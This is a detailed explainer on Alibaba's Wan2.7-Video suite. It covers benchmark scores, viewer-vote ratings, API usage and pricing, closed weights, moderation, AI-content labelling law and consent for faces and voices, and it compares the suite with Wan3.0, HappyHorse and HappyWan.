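Another task is about packing. In one case, an open canvas bag stands on a table with a bottle of sunscreen, a rolled towel, an open parasol and a full glass of lemonade. The instruction is to pack everything suitable, without a list of items. The model has to infer that the parasol is too big and the lemonade would spill.

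Google's Gemini 3 Flash judges each video in two ways. For completeness, it gives 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial success and 1 for success. It also goes through a checklist of rules and counts how often the video breaks each one. A rule broken x times earns 1/(x + 1), and the final score is

score = completeness × average score for the rules

Suppose the car drives correctly but stops halfway. Its completeness is 0.5, and it breaks one of the five maze rules, the one about stopping on the red square:

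0.5 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.45

If the model packs the sunscreen and the towel but also packs the lemonade, completeness is still 1, because the packing standard allows one mistake. But the lemonade breaks three of the seven packing rules, so the score is 5.5/7, or about 0.79. A video in which nothing moves scores zero, however many rules it follows.

The judge's choices between pairs of videos matched people's 73% of the time. That is good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to separate models whose scores differ by only a point.

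### How far Wan2.7 gets

Wan2.7 came sixth of the nine models. The table shows its scores and those of four others, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the percentage of videos that completed the task without breaking any rule.

| Model | Score | Completeness | Rules | Perfect videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.0 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 14.0% |
| Sora 2 | 36.7 | 52.2 | 64.0 | 6.2% |
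| Wan2.7 | 35.7 | 50.8 | 64.3 | 7.9% |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 | 46.9 | 60.6 | 5.3% |
| Wan2.2 (open) | 21.6 | 32.8 | 59.8 | 2.3% |

Wan2.7's average is lower than the 45 points for the car that stops halfway. It follows the rules almost as well as Seedance 2.0 but makes much less progress on the tasks. It did best at handling objects, where it came third with 47.1, and worst at puzzles with strict rules, where it scored 24.5. It scored 33.9 at sorting and selecting objects, ten points below the next commercial model.

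People solved 97% of the cases. The comparison slightly favors them, because they only had to draw a path on the picture or explain their answer aloud, rather than produce ten seconds of video without a glitch.

To save money, the researchers ran only half of the cases for each task, about 405 per model. They checked the effect by running every case of six tasks on five models, not including Wan2.7. The half-set scores were 2.3 points lower on average, and 3.7 points lower for Sora 2. The bottom two models swap places in the table, although He and colleagues write that the order stayed the same. The order of Wan2.7 and Sora 2, which are one point apart, is therefore uncertain. Wan2.7's lead over Wan2.2 and its gap to Seedance 2.0 are far too large to result from using half the cases.

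To see how mistakes arise, the researchers also decoded unfinished videos from four open models at several stages of generation. Between one stage and the next, a wrong solution turned into a right one less than 1% of the time. More often, one wrong solution replaced another, and the solution hardly changed in the second half of generation. If Wan2.7 behaves the same way, a car that takes a wrong turn early in generation will still take it in the finished video, and the customer would do better to try again with a new seed than to rely on the remaining steps to correct the route.

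### Directing a scene over several turns

In VGI-Bench, the model gets all its instructions at once. WBench, which Ying and colleagues published in May 2026, tests how well models follow a series of instructions given one after another. One of its cases begins with a person on a snowy mountain. The user has the person walk forward and then jump, makes a helicopter appear, and switches to the view from the cockpit. The benchmark has 289 such cases with 1,058 turns, an average of 3.7 each.

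Some of the 20 models are built for this and respond continuously to key presses or camera positions. Wan2.7 only makes finished clips, so the researchers had it take turns:

1. The model receives the opening picture, a description of the scene and the first instruction, and generates a clip.
2. A program takes the last frame of that clip.
3. The model receives this frame as a new first frame, with the description of the scene and the next instruction.
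4. The process repeats until the last turn.

Each turn passes only its last frame to the next, so the movement is lost, as it is when customers join separate clips. If the camera has turned away from a cabin, the model has only the written description to recreate it from. Starting from a clip instead of a frame would preserve the movement, but the researchers used the same last-frame method for all nine models that take written instructions.

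Ying and colleagues give scores out of 100 and don't combine them into an overall ranking. The places in this table come from sorting those scores from highest to lowest.

| Measure | Wan2.7 | Place | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the described scene and subject | 91.4 | 1st of 20 | Kling 3.0, 91.0 |
| Physics | 71.8 | 1st of 20 | LingBot-World, 71.2 |
| Video quality | 81.5 | 2nd of 20 | Seedance 1.5, 82.1 |
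| Consistency | 81.6 | 12th of 20 | LingBot-World, 89.9 |
| Navigation | 66.0 | 17th of 20 | HY-World 1.5, 87.5 |
| Events, such as the helicopter | 84.0 | 1st of 9 | Kling 3.0, 81.4 |
| The subject's actions | 83.4 | 2nd of 9 | Kling 3.0, 85.6 |
| Changes of viewpoint | 55.0 | Joint 1st of 9 | Kling 3.0, 55.0 |

Wan2.7 is therefore among the best models at producing what the user asks to see, but among the worst at moving through the scene. To score navigation, a program reconstructs the camera's path from the video and compares it with the requested path. Models that take written instructions are at a disadvantage because "turn left" doesn't specify how many degrees, while HY-World 1.5 receives exact camera positions. However, Wan2.7 also scores slightly below the average of 67.6 for models that take text. Small errors in position add up, and across the models navigation scores fell by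 33 points between the first turn and the fourth or later. Wan2.7's scores for events and actions stayed fairly steady.

Its consistency score needs two qualifications. One is in its favour: a model can look consistent by hardly moving. LongCat-Video scores 83.3 for returning to a place that looks the same as before, but only 66.2 on a version of the measure that penalises still videos. Wan2.7 scores 71.0 on both. (Some of the researchers work at Meituan, which makes LongCat-Video.)

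The other concerns cuts. In the 158 cases that test navigation, 92.4% of Wan2.7's videos had no unexpected cut. In all 289 cases, the figure was 65.6%, the lowest of the nine text-driven models. The share of videos with a cut in the other 131 cases must therefore be about

(0.344 × 289 − 0.076 × 158) / 131 ≈ 0.67

or two in three. Changes of viewpoint can't excuse this, because Kling 3.0 did equally well at them and avoided cuts in 92.7% of all its videos. A likelier cause is that Wan2.7 adds shots on its own, as the text-to-video model can when the prompt doesn't specify a single shot. Someone directing a continuous scene should probably ask for a single shot in every turn.

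The automatic scores seem trustworthy for ranking models. The researchers had 400 people compare pairs of videos, and the ranking from the automatic scores matched people's preferences with a correlation of at least 0.94 on all ten aspects checked. But each check covered only four to six models, and so few are easier to rank correctly.

### How votes become a rating

Viewer-preference rankings have no checklist. A website shows a visitor two videos made from the same prompt or picture, without naming the models, and the visitor chooses the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on the same scale as in the editing rankings, where the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other:

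A's share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

The formula also works in reverse. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, its odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is

400 × log₁₀(1.5) ≈ 70 points

If B beats C by the same margin, A should be about 141 points ahead of C and win 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two directly. Real votes never fit together this neatly, so the site finds the ratings that best fit all of them. Statisticians call this a Bradley–Terry model, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) mentions it for several of the site's rankings. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calls its ratings Elo scores, after the chess system, which traditionally updates ratings after each game.

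| Gap in points | Wins for the higher model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

With thousands of votes, a 50-point rating gap between two models can be well outside the margin of error. But a viewer would still prefer the lower-rated model's video 43% of the time, so the gap may not matter much to a customer. PonPon's *AI Video Benchmarks Explained* mixes up statistical and practical significance when it calls small gaps noise and treats models within 30 to 50 points as tied.

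As with the editing rankings, ratings from different sites can't be compared directly. The same model is rated 1,429 on Arena but 1,085 on Artificial Analysis, which seems to fix Seedance 1.5 Pro at exactly 1,000.

### Where Wan2.7 stands with viewers

Arena, a site that ranks many kinds of AI model by public vote, added Wan2.7's text-to-video model on 29 May 2026. In a post the next day, which the website traeai (2026) copied, Arena announced that the 25 April snapshot had come third. The post doesn't include a rating or the number of votes. On 12 May, the second-ranked model had 1,435 points and the third had 1,372, so Wan2.7 probably joined well behind at least one of the two models above it.

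There is more information about image-to-video:

| Site and date | Place | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 24 June 2026 | 5th | 1,434 | Not given |
| Arena, 1 December 2026 | 14th of 51 | 1,429 | 2,699,223 for all models together |
| Artificial Analysis, about August 2026 (with sound) | 7th of 31 | 1,085 ± 8 | 5,124 for Wan2.7 |

The June result comes from another post by Arena, which traeai also copied. Wan2.7 was then ahead of every version of Veo 3.1. By December, according to Arena (2026), it had fallen nine places but lost only five points. Most of the models that overtook it, including Alibaba's Wan3.0, had joined the ranking since June. The new leader, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, was 81 points ahead, so viewers should prefer it to Wan2.7 about 61% of the time.

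Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* is undated, but its newest models are from August 2026. Wan2.7 is level with Veo 3.1 and HappyHorse 1.0, and its true rank is estimated to be between 7th and 10th. Seedance 2.0 leads with a score of 1,191 and should beat Wan2.7 about 65% of the time.

Wan2.6, which is four months older, is second from last in the same ranking with 892 points, 193 below Wan2.7. The gap implies that viewers would prefer Wan2.7 in about three out of four comparisons. This is a large improvement, given that both versions have the same maximum video length and resolution.

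There is less evidence on text-to-video. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, in a version from about June 2026, ranks Wan2.6 15th but doesn't include Wan2.7.

### Why the rankings disagree

VGI-Bench measures whether a video reaches a goal by permitted means, WBench whether a scene survives a series of instructions, and the votes which of two videos people like more. Some models do well whatever the test, but others change places:

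| Model | VGI-Bench | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.0 | 1,191 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 44.4 | 1,184 |
| Kling 3.0 (720p) | 44.0 | 1,066 |
| Wan2.7 | 35.7 | 1,085 |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 | 1,084 |

Kling 3.0 scores eight points higher than Wan2.7 at solving tasks but slightly lower with viewers. One reason is that the two tests reward different behaviour. A casual viewer may not notice if the toy car passes through one wall while gliding smoothly through the maze, but this counts against the video on the checklist. Voters also write their own prompts, which may have many acceptable results, while the beach bag task has only one. Sound can also influence votes, but VGI-Bench's judge sees only frames.

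High video quality doesn't guarantee good control either. Across WBench's 20 models, video quality correlated strongly with physics scores (0.84) but hardly at all with navigation scores (−0.12). Wan2.7 fits this pattern, ranking first for physics and 17th for navigation.

Training on reasoning tasks can also make a large difference. He and colleagues tested a version of Wan2.2 that other researchers had trained further on a million artificial reasoning examples. Its score rose from 21.6 to 40.2, putting the older open model ahead of Wan2.7. It gained 40 points on tasks that closely resembled the new examples, but only six on unrelated tasks. Much of the gap between commercial models may therefore depend on whether their makers trained them on puzzles, and Alibaba hasn't said whether it did this for Wan2.7.

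## Access, price, labelling and content rules

People can try Wan2.7-Video on the Wan website. To use the API, a customer needs a key, which is a code that identifies their account. The key, the model and the web address that receives requests must all belong to the same region, so a key from Beijing doesn't work in Singapore.

### From request to finished file

Each request creates a task, which waits in a queue before it runs. The customer's software uses the task number to check the status until it changes to "succeeded" or "failed". A successful task returns a link to an MP4 file.

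One of Alibaba Cloud's sample jobs turns a five-second clip into claymation. The job spent ten seconds in the queue and ran for 3 minutes and 44 seconds. Software that checked its status every 15 seconds would have made about 16 requests.

The link and task number expire after 24 hours, when Alibaba deletes the video. A customer who forgets to download it has to pay for another run, which will probably give a different result even with the same seed. Resending a request that seems slow creates a second task and a second charge.

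Large customers may run into the request limits. The text-to-video, reference-to-video and editing models each accept 300 new requests a minute, and Alibaba Cloud allows 20 status checks a second by default. A company that sends 300 requests a minute, each taking four minutes, has 1,200 jobs in progress. Checking each one every 15 seconds takes 80 checks a second, four times the limit. For this situation, Alibaba recommends callbacks, which notify the customer's software when a job finishes in Model Studio.

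### Which version is running

A customer can request a model by its plain name, such as wan2.7-t2v, or by the name of a dated snapshot. The choice of snapshots in Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation and editing*, a guide to its current models, differs from model to model:

| Model | Snapshots |
|---|---|
| Text-to-video | 25 April and 12 June 2026 |
| Image-to-video | 25 April 2026 |
| Reference-to-video | 12 June 2026 |
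| Video editing | None |

The test results may not apply to the June versions. WBench and MSAVBench came out in May, so they can't have tested those versions, and Arena's third place for text-to-video went to the April snapshot. CAST-Bench appeared in November and could have used either version. Nobody outside Alibaba can easily tell how much the version affects the results, because Alibaba Cloud's descriptions of the two text-to-video snapshots are identical except for the date.

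The editing model is the hardest to keep at a fixed version because it has no snapshot. Alibaba could change the model without changing its name, and customers couldn't request the earlier version. A company that depends on a particular edit should keep a few test clips and rerun them periodically to check for changes.

### What a second of video costs

All four models have the same list prices. These come from Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, in a version from September 2026 or later, and exclude temporary discounts:

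| Region and scope | 720p, per second | 1080p, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 0.60 yuan | 1.00 yuan |
| Singapore, "Global" | 0.60 yuan | 1.00 yuan |
| Singapore, "International" | 0.73 yuan | 1.10 yuan |

The scope concerns which data centres may do the work. The International option costs 22% more at 720p but only 10% more at 1080p. The uneven gap makes sense if Alibaba set these prices in dollars, because the unrounded figures are exact multiples of round dollar amounts:

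0.733924 = 0.10 × 7.33924

1.100886 = 0.15 × 7.33924

The International prices are therefore almost certainly 10 and 15 US cents a second. This also explains the slightly higher yuan prices on the product pages for the dated snapshots, 0.74942 and 1.12413, which are the same 10 and 15 cents converted at a different exchange rate.

The Tokyo prices have a similar problem. For both reference-to-video and editing, Alibaba Cloud lists 0.086012 yuan a second for 720p and 0.143353 for 1080p, about one seventh of the Beijing prices. These figures are apparently in dollars but mislabelled as yuan, because they equal the Beijing prices of 0.6 and 1 yuan multiplied by 0.143353, which is about what one yuan is worth in dollars. The text-to-video page supports this reading, since it lists Tokyo at 0.6 and 1 yuan.

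None of the four models has a free quota, though Alibaba Cloud offers a savings plan for image-to-video. Resolution defaults to 1080p in text-to-video and editing, so a customer who doesn't set it pays two thirds more than for 720p.

### Four worked bills

The price per second is the same for every model, but the number of seconds on the bill isn't. For text-to-video and image-to-video, Alibaba charges only for the output. For reference-to-video, it adds up to five seconds of reference video, and for editing, it adds the whole source clip. At Beijing prices, this gives:

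| Job | Seconds billed | 720p | 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-second detective story from text | 15 | 9 yuan | 15 yuan |
| Edit of a 5-second clip | 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 yuan | 10 yuan |
| 10-second clip with at least 5 seconds of reference video | 5 + 10 = 15 | 9 yuan | 15 yuan |
| 63-second video made from five chained clips | 5 × 15 = 75 | 45 yuan | 75 yuan |

Each continuation in the chain repeats three seconds of the previous clip, so the finished video costs about 0.71 yuan per second at 720p instead of 0.60.

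In the reference example of the singer with the guitar, the customer could save a third by supplying a photograph instead of a video, because the formula charges for references only when they are videos. At 720p, the price would fall from 9 yuan to 6.

Customers can save money by trimming a clip before uploading it. If they need only the first two seconds of a ten-second clip but upload all of it and shorten the result with the duration setting, they are billed for 10 + 2 = 12 seconds, or 7.2 yuan at 720p. If they trim the clip first, they are billed for four seconds, or 2.4 yuan. The older editing model, VACE, charges only for its output, at 0.7 yuan a second, so editing a five-second clip would cost 3.5 yuan, though without sound.

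### The cost of failed takes

Alibaba doesn't charge for requests that return an error. It charges full price for a completed video even if the result is flawed, for example if a character has six fingers or speaks the wrong line.

The number of attempts therefore matters more than the price of each one. In July 2026, Yicai reported an estimate by a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that professionals using mainstream video models generate 20 to 50 clips for every shot that meets basic requirements. The team had an interest in a high number because it was launching a system that supposedly cuts this to three or fewer. The report doesn't include the number of professionals or the results for each model, and it mentions Wan only as one of the generators that the new system can control.

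If the estimate applied to Wan2.7, a five-second shot at 720p would cost 60 to 150 yuan instead of 3. The one-minute chain would cost 900 to 2,250 yuan if every link took as many attempts. Waiting would be less of a problem for separate shots, because a customer can generate twenty takes at once, but in a chain the customer needs an acceptable version of each link before generating the next.

At these prices, trying one edit on a nearly usable clip usually seems worth the money. Editing a five-second clip costs the same as two new takes, so it is the better choice if it is more than twice as likely to work. At twenty to fifty attempts per usable shot, each take succeeds 2% to 5% of the time, so an edit would have to succeed more than 4% to 10% of the time. In CoVEBench, 57% of Wan2.7's individual edits passed every check. The two figures measure different things, and a customer may reject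 a clip that passes a checklist, but the gap is large.

Customers can also test a script on the "flash" version of Wan2.6's image-to-video model, which costs 0.3 yuan a second at 720p with sound, half the price of Wan2.7. The test can show whether a line of dialogue fits into a shot, but not how the scene will look in Wan2.7.

### Are the weights open?

No. Wan2.7-Video is available only as a service, although several websites describe it as open.

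Cliprise, which sells access to AI video models, gives a typical example in *Wan 2.7 Video Suite Is Here* (2026). It wrote that all four models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, and that the weights are on Model Studio and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. ZOOOP, another reseller, also advertises open weights for "self-hosting" while selling access through an API.

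Runpod, a company that rents out graphics chips, contradicts them. It reports that Alibaba's official Wan page on Hugging Face has weights up to Wan2.2 but none for Wan2.5, 2.6 or 2.7. Runpod would have good reason to advertise the newer weights if they existed, since people could rent its chips to run them.

In July 2025, Wan-AI's *Wan2.2 T2V A14B* (2025), the official download page for one of the Wan2.2 models, announced the release of the weights and the code to run them. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Releases Wan2.2 to Uplift Cinematic Video Production* named three sites where people could download the models. The announcement for Wan2.7-Video, by contrast, names only Alibaba's own services.

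Cliprise's article has other errors that make it unreliable. It states that Wan2.6 has no reference-to-video model and generates video at 720p, but Alibaba lists a Wan2.6 reference model and 1080p output. The licence may also have been carried over from an earlier version, like the parameter count on PonPon's page.

Alibaba still publishes some model weights. According to Atlas Cloud, Alibaba released an open character-animation model, Wan2.2-Animate-2-14B, on 7 August 2026, one day after Wan3.0 entered public testing as a closed model. Atlas Cloud interprets this as Alibaba selling its main generators and giving away the more specialised tools. The releases so far fit that pattern, but Alibaba may not have a fixed policy.

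Because the weights are closed, customers can't run Wan2.7 on their own machines or train it further on their own footage. A hospital that can't send patient videos to an outside company would have to use an open model such as Wan2.2 or VACE. Customers' right to use their clips commercially depends on their agreement with Alibaba or the reseller, rather than on an Apache licence.

### What moderation checks

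Alibaba checks requests before and after generation. According to the launch manual for the editing model, the system reviews the prompt, any images and the finished video. If it objects, the customer gets one of two errors:

- "IPInfringementSuspect" presumably means that something looks like protected material, such as a famous cartoon character.
- "DataInspectionFailed" seems to cover other forbidden content.

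The manual doesn't list what is forbidden, so a customer whose request fails may have to guess which word or picture caused it. If a prompt passes the first check but fails the second, the customer may wait several minutes and receive no video, though there is no charge.

The list of inputs leaves out the source video and its sound. The final check should catch most forbidden pictures in a source video, because an edit usually keeps much of the original. It is less clear whether anything checks the sound. If someone changed a politician's words in a real interview, the picture would barely change, and a check of the frames alone might find nothing wrong.

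### The "AI-generated" mark and the law

All the models can add a small "AI-generated" label to the lower right corner of the video. The label is off by default, but several of Alibaba's sample requests turn it on, including the one for the detective story, so customers who copy the samples may get it without choosing it. Anyone can crop the label out or cover it afterwards.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require two kinds of label. An explicit label can be seen or heard, and for video it must appear clearly on the opening frame and near the player. An implicit label is information in the file's metadata, such as the name of the service that generated the content. Online platforms must check for this information and tell viewers when they find it.

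Alibaba's default doesn't necessarily break the rules. They let a service supply a video without the visible label if the user asks for one, provided that the user agreement explains the user's duty to label and the service keeps records for at least six months. A business that builds an app on the API may also count as the service provider for its own users, and so be responsible for the visible label. But a user who leaves a setting unchanged hasn't clearly asked for an unlabelled video. Alibaba's text-to-video and editing manuals also don't mention a metadata label. In any case, whoever publishes the clip in China must declare that it is AI-generated, and the rules forbid maliciously removing or hiding labels.

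In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires the system's provider to mark its output in a form that software can detect. A short text label in the corner of the video may not meet this requirement. Professional users have to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as generated or altered content that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. For obviously artistic or satirical work, they can make the disclosure in a way that doesn't interfere with the viewing.

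EU and Chinese rules would treat Alibaba's sample videos differently. A company could publish the cartoon cat general in Europe without a deepfake notice because the clip couldn't pass as authentic, but in China the company would still have to declare it as AI-generated. If the man with the guitar were a real musician, his clip would probably need a notice in Europe too. The EU's marking duty has an exception for tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the source. Correcting a clip's colour might qualify, but giving two girls new lines almost certainly wouldn't.

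These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that generators on the market before August 2026 should have until 2 February 2027 to add the machine-readable mark. Wan2.7 came out in April 2026, so it could qualify for such a delay, but Alibaba's current obligation depends on the final wording of the amendment. The proposal didn't delay the duty to disclose deepfakes, so European customers would still have to label theirs from August 2026, even if Alibaba hadn't added its mark.

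### Using someone else's face or voice

The reference-to-video model needs only a picture and a few seconds of speech to put a person into a new scene. The editing model can change what someone says in existing footage. Its manual describes no setting for recording consent and no rule about whose face or voice a customer may use. Any such rule would have to be in Alibaba's service agreement, which customers would need to check before uploading a picture of anyone else. Moderation can't replace permission, because an automatic filter can't tell from a picture of a private person whether she agreed to its use.

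Chinese rules on synthetic media from January 2023 require services that can edit faces or voices to remind users to tell the person concerned and get their separate consent. China's Civil Code also protects a person's likeness and gives similar protection to their voice. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court applied the protection for voices to AI in a case brought by a voice actor. The court held that a company's copyright in recordings it had made of her didn't give it the right to have her voice cloned.

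The same distinction matters for Wan2.7's customers. An actor who agreed to appear in an advertisement hasn't necessarily agreed to say new lines in it, or to appear in another one made without her. A useful release form would cover her face and voice separately and specify whether the company may change her words. It should also state how long the company may keep the reference files, since it can use the same portrait and ten-second recording to generate any number of new scenes.

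## How the four models differ, and what Alibaba's later models changed

A customer with permission to use an actor's face and voice still has to choose among the four models. The choice depends mostly on what material they already have and how much of it they need to keep in the final video.

| | Text-to-video | Image-to-video | Reference-to-video | Video editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main input | A prompt | A first frame or an opening clip | A prompt and at least one reference | One clip of 2–10 s |
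| Optional input | A recording | A last frame; a recording, unless there is an opening clip | A first frame, voice recordings | Images |
| Longest result | 15 s | 15 s, including any opening clip | 15 s, or 10 s if any reference is a video | 10 s |
| References | None | None | 1–5 images or videos | Up to 3 images at launch, 4 in later documentation |
| Sound | Generated, or the supplied recording | Generated, or the supplied recording | Generated, with voices copied from recordings | Kept from the source or regenerated |
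| What stays fixed | Only a supplied recording | The supplied frames or opening clip | How people and things look and sound, but not where they are | Everything outside the edit, if it works |

Alibaba Cloud's April guide to choosing a model has a dash for the editing model's audio support. But the model's manual describes audio settings, so the dash may only mean that the model isn't meant for creating a soundtrack from scratch.

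### In what sense the system is unified

In its launch announcement, Alibaba Cloud called Wan2.7-Video a "single cohesive system". For a programmer, this is partly true. Requests for all four models go to the same web address and have the same main parts: a model name, a prompt with a list of files, and settings such as resolution. Programmers also collect the results in the same way.

However, HappyHorse, a separate line of Alibaba video models, also uses the shared address. According to APIYI, a reseller, HappyHorse customers also switch between four tasks by changing the model name. The common format is therefore a feature of Alibaba's cloud platform, not evidence that one network performs all four tasks.

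Alibaba hasn't disclosed whether the four Wan2.7 models share a network. They could have a common base with different final training. But Alibaba evidently manages them as separate products, since it releases snapshots on different dates and offers no snapshot of the editing model.

To switch tasks, a customer has to change the input labels as well as the model name. The same portrait is labeled "first_frame" for image-to-video and "reference_image" for reference-to-video. The length limits also differ. Editing a generated video takes a second request, and the customer has to supply again anything it needs from the first. The suite is unified in that its models can work on one another's output.

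### One job across three models

Suppose a customer wants a 15-second version of Alibaba's scene with the singer and the woman who brings him sunflowers. She asks him to play the song again, and he agrees. The customer then decides to change the singer's answer.

1. **Generate the scene.** The customer sends reference-to-video the singer's video, the pictures and the two voice recordings. Because one reference is a video, the scene can last at most 10 seconds.
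2. **Extend it.** The customer sends the result to image-to-video as an opening clip and sets the duration to 15. The model adds five seconds in which the singer says "All right, once more" and starts to play.
3. **Change the line.** The customer asks the editing model to replace his answer with "Only if you sing too".

The third step fails if the customer uploads the whole video, which is five seconds over the editing limit. The duration setting doesn't help, since it shortens the result rather than the upload. The customer has to cut out a piece in other software, edit it and put it back.

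Editing only the last five seconds, the obvious choice, has two drawbacks. First, the singer's only speech in that piece is the line to be replaced, so the model has very little of his voice to copy. A longer piece, from 5 to 15 seconds, might still miss his remark about the weather at the beginning. Second, changing the line requires the setting that lets the model regenerate sound. If it regenerates the guitar music too, the song may jump where the edited piece begins.

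The best place to cut is where the camera angle changes, since viewers expect the picture to change there. If the line had been in the first ten seconds, the customer could have edited the scene before extending it and avoided the cut.

Even a ten-second result may run slightly over the limit. In a sample response from Alibaba Cloud, the source and edited clips each measure 5.02 seconds, although Alibaba treats them as five-second clips. The manual doesn't mention any tolerance, but trimming a few frames before uploading would avoid the risk.

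If the reference video and the edit are each five seconds long and every step works the first time, Alibaba would bill 40 seconds (15 + 15 + 10) for this 15-second video, or 24 yuan at 720p in Beijing.

### HappyHorse accepts more pictures but no voices

HappyHorse 1.0 appeared in April 2026, the same month as Wan2.7-Video, as a parallel product rather than a replacement. 302.AI's product page, *happyhorse-1.0-r2v* (2026), attributes it to Alibaba's ATH Innovation Business Unit. HappyHorse divides the work in much the same way as Wan2.7.

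HappyHorse's reference model accepts up to nine images, compared with Wan2.7's five images and videos, and generates clips of 3 to 15 seconds, according to Alibaba Cloud's *HappyHorse reference-to-video API reference* (2026). A customer could use the nine images to show all five friends, their kitchen and three props. But the model accepts only images as references, so the customer can't choose a voice for each friend. The prompt limit is 2,500 characters, half of Wan2.7's.

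HappyHorse may be faster than Wan2.7. In Alibaba's sample response for HappyHorse, a five-second clip at 720p took 40 seconds to generate, while the Wan2.7 samples took from about four minutes to almost 17 minutes. These are single jobs of different kinds, so they don't show a typical difference in speed.

Cloudflare charges 14 US cents a second for the later HappyHorse 1.1 at 720p and 18 at 1080p, according to its page *HappyHorse 1.1 T2V*. Alibaba's own International prices for Wan2.7 are 10 and 15 cents. HappyHorse's main attraction is probably its editing, since HappyHorse 1.0 was better than Wan2.7 in CoVEBench at preserving the parts of a clip that should have stayed the same.

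### Wan3.0 puts every task under one name

Wan3.0 entered public testing on 6 August 2026, and eWeek reported its general launch on 24 August. It comes closer to what "unified" suggests because, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Wan3.0 Video Generation*, customers can generate, extend and edit video without switching models. They can still choose a "Prime" version. The labels on the files and the wording of the prompt determine the task.

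This means customers specify the task in the prompt instead of by choosing a model. A clip has the same label whether the customer wants to edit it, extend it or use it as a reference. Alibaba therefore tells customers to include words such as "edit video", "remove" or "extend". Without them, the system could use a clip as a reference for a new scene when the customer only wanted a small correction.

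The terms for extending a clip in Alibaba's translated manual can mislead English speakers, because "backward extension" adds footage after the clip and "forward extension" adds footage before it. A customer who wants to see what happens next can avoid confusion by describing that in plain words. The ability to add footage before a clip is an improvement on Wan2.7.

Wan3.0 generates up to 30 seconds at a time, so the singer's 15-second scene no longer needs an extension. Alibaba recommends four to six seconds per shot. That should help with dialogue, because each shot has time for 10 to 15 words, about twice as many as in the detective story.

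Wan3.0 also raises the editing limit from 10 seconds to 15, with the input and output together limited to 30 seconds. The singer's scene now just fits, and the customer can supply a voice recording with the edit, which solves the problem of having too little of his speech to copy. But Wan3.0 can edit only half of its longest clip, which is 30 seconds, in one request, while Wan2.7 can edit two thirds of its own longest clip.

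The 30-second total affects extensions too. The output includes the supplied clip, so that clip counts twice. For a clip of x seconds, the most new footage each model can add is:

Wan2.7: 15 − x

Wan3.0: 30 − 2x = 2 · (15 − x)

Wan3.0 can therefore add exactly twice as much footage to any clip that both models accept. With three-second overlaps, it needs three requests instead of five to pass one minute. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* classes Wan3.0 Prime among the systems that generate the whole event again, so customers may want to check that the original footage is unchanged.

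Customers can supply up to 10 images, 5 videos and 5 recordings as references. The videos can total up to 15 seconds, and the recordings another 15. Customers can also turn the sound off, an option that the manual for Wan2.7's text-to-video model doesn't list.

Yet Wan3.0 removes some useful combinations. A request can't contain both a first or last frame and any kind of reference file, including video and audio. This rules out:

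- a first frame with a recording, as in the example of the rapping boy
- a first frame with separate portraits of the characters
- an opening clip with a last frame, the combination behind Alibaba's claim about removing the "braking" effect.

A customer can still supply the boy's picture and the rap as references, but the picture then guides his appearance and doesn't have to be the exact opening frame. Wan2.7 is the more capable model for someone who needs to control both ends of a continued clip.

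### Reading documents and spreadsheets

Wan3.0 also accepts a document or a public web page. Yicai's *阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测* (2026) lists formats including Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF, with a limit of 100 MB and 50 pages. In one of Alibaba's examples, Wan3.0 turns a presentation about smart glasses into an advertisement.

In another example, the model turns a sales spreadsheet into a 22-second report with animated charts. This is weak evidence that it can read the spreadsheet, because the prompt contains most of the figures, identified cell by cell, and the model could draw the charts from the prompt alone.

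The prompt also mistakenly gives two different figures for January's sales, "$1,580" on screen and 15.8 million dollars in the narration, so a model that follows it perfectly will reproduce the mismatch. The spreadsheet's figures are presumably in units of 10,000 dollars, as is common in Chinese accounts.

Customers should check such videos for the model's mistakes as well. According to the Yicai item, whose page tags include "advertisement" and "Alibaba Cloud", Wan3.0 still has room for improvement in sound quality and text accuracy. Those are serious weaknesses for a narrated chart. Alibaba didn't publish error rates for either, so customers can't tell how much checking to expect.

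Wan3.0 costs 0.3 yuan a second at 480p, 0.6 at 720p and 1.2 at 1080p. The 720p price is the same as Wan2.7's in Beijing, but the 1080p price is a fifth higher. The 480p option is useful for testing a script before paying for the final version.

### HappyWan makes longer clips and edits by timestamp

Chinese outlets report that Alibaba released HappyWan on 8 December 2026. Alibaba described it as a new model based on both Wan and HappyHorse, in a statement reproduced in IT之家's *阿里巴巴推出AI视频生成模型HappyWan* (2026). The table compares it with the earlier models. Prices are per second, in yuan unless marked otherwise.

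| | Wan2.7-Video | HappyHorse | Wan3.0 | HappyWan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest clip | 15 s | 15 s | 30 s | 45 s |
| References for a new clip | 5 images or videos | 9 images (version 1.0) | 10 images, 5 videos, 5 recordings | 50 images, 10 videos, 10 recordings |
| Price at 720p | 0.6 | $0.14 (version 1.1) | 0.6 | 0.6, or 0.9 for Prime |
| Price at 1080p | 1.0 | $0.18 (version 1.1) | 1.2 | 1.2, or 1.8 for Prime |

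The HappyWan prices come from *实测阿里 HappyWan，我终于体会到了 AI 拍大片的快乐* (2026), a hands-on review by the Chinese technology site ifanr. A 45-second HappyWan video costs 27 yuan at 720p. Making the same video with Wan2.7 would take four requests with three-second overlaps and at least 54 billed seconds, or 32.4 yuan, and the result would have three joins. However, each failed attempt at a long clip costs more.

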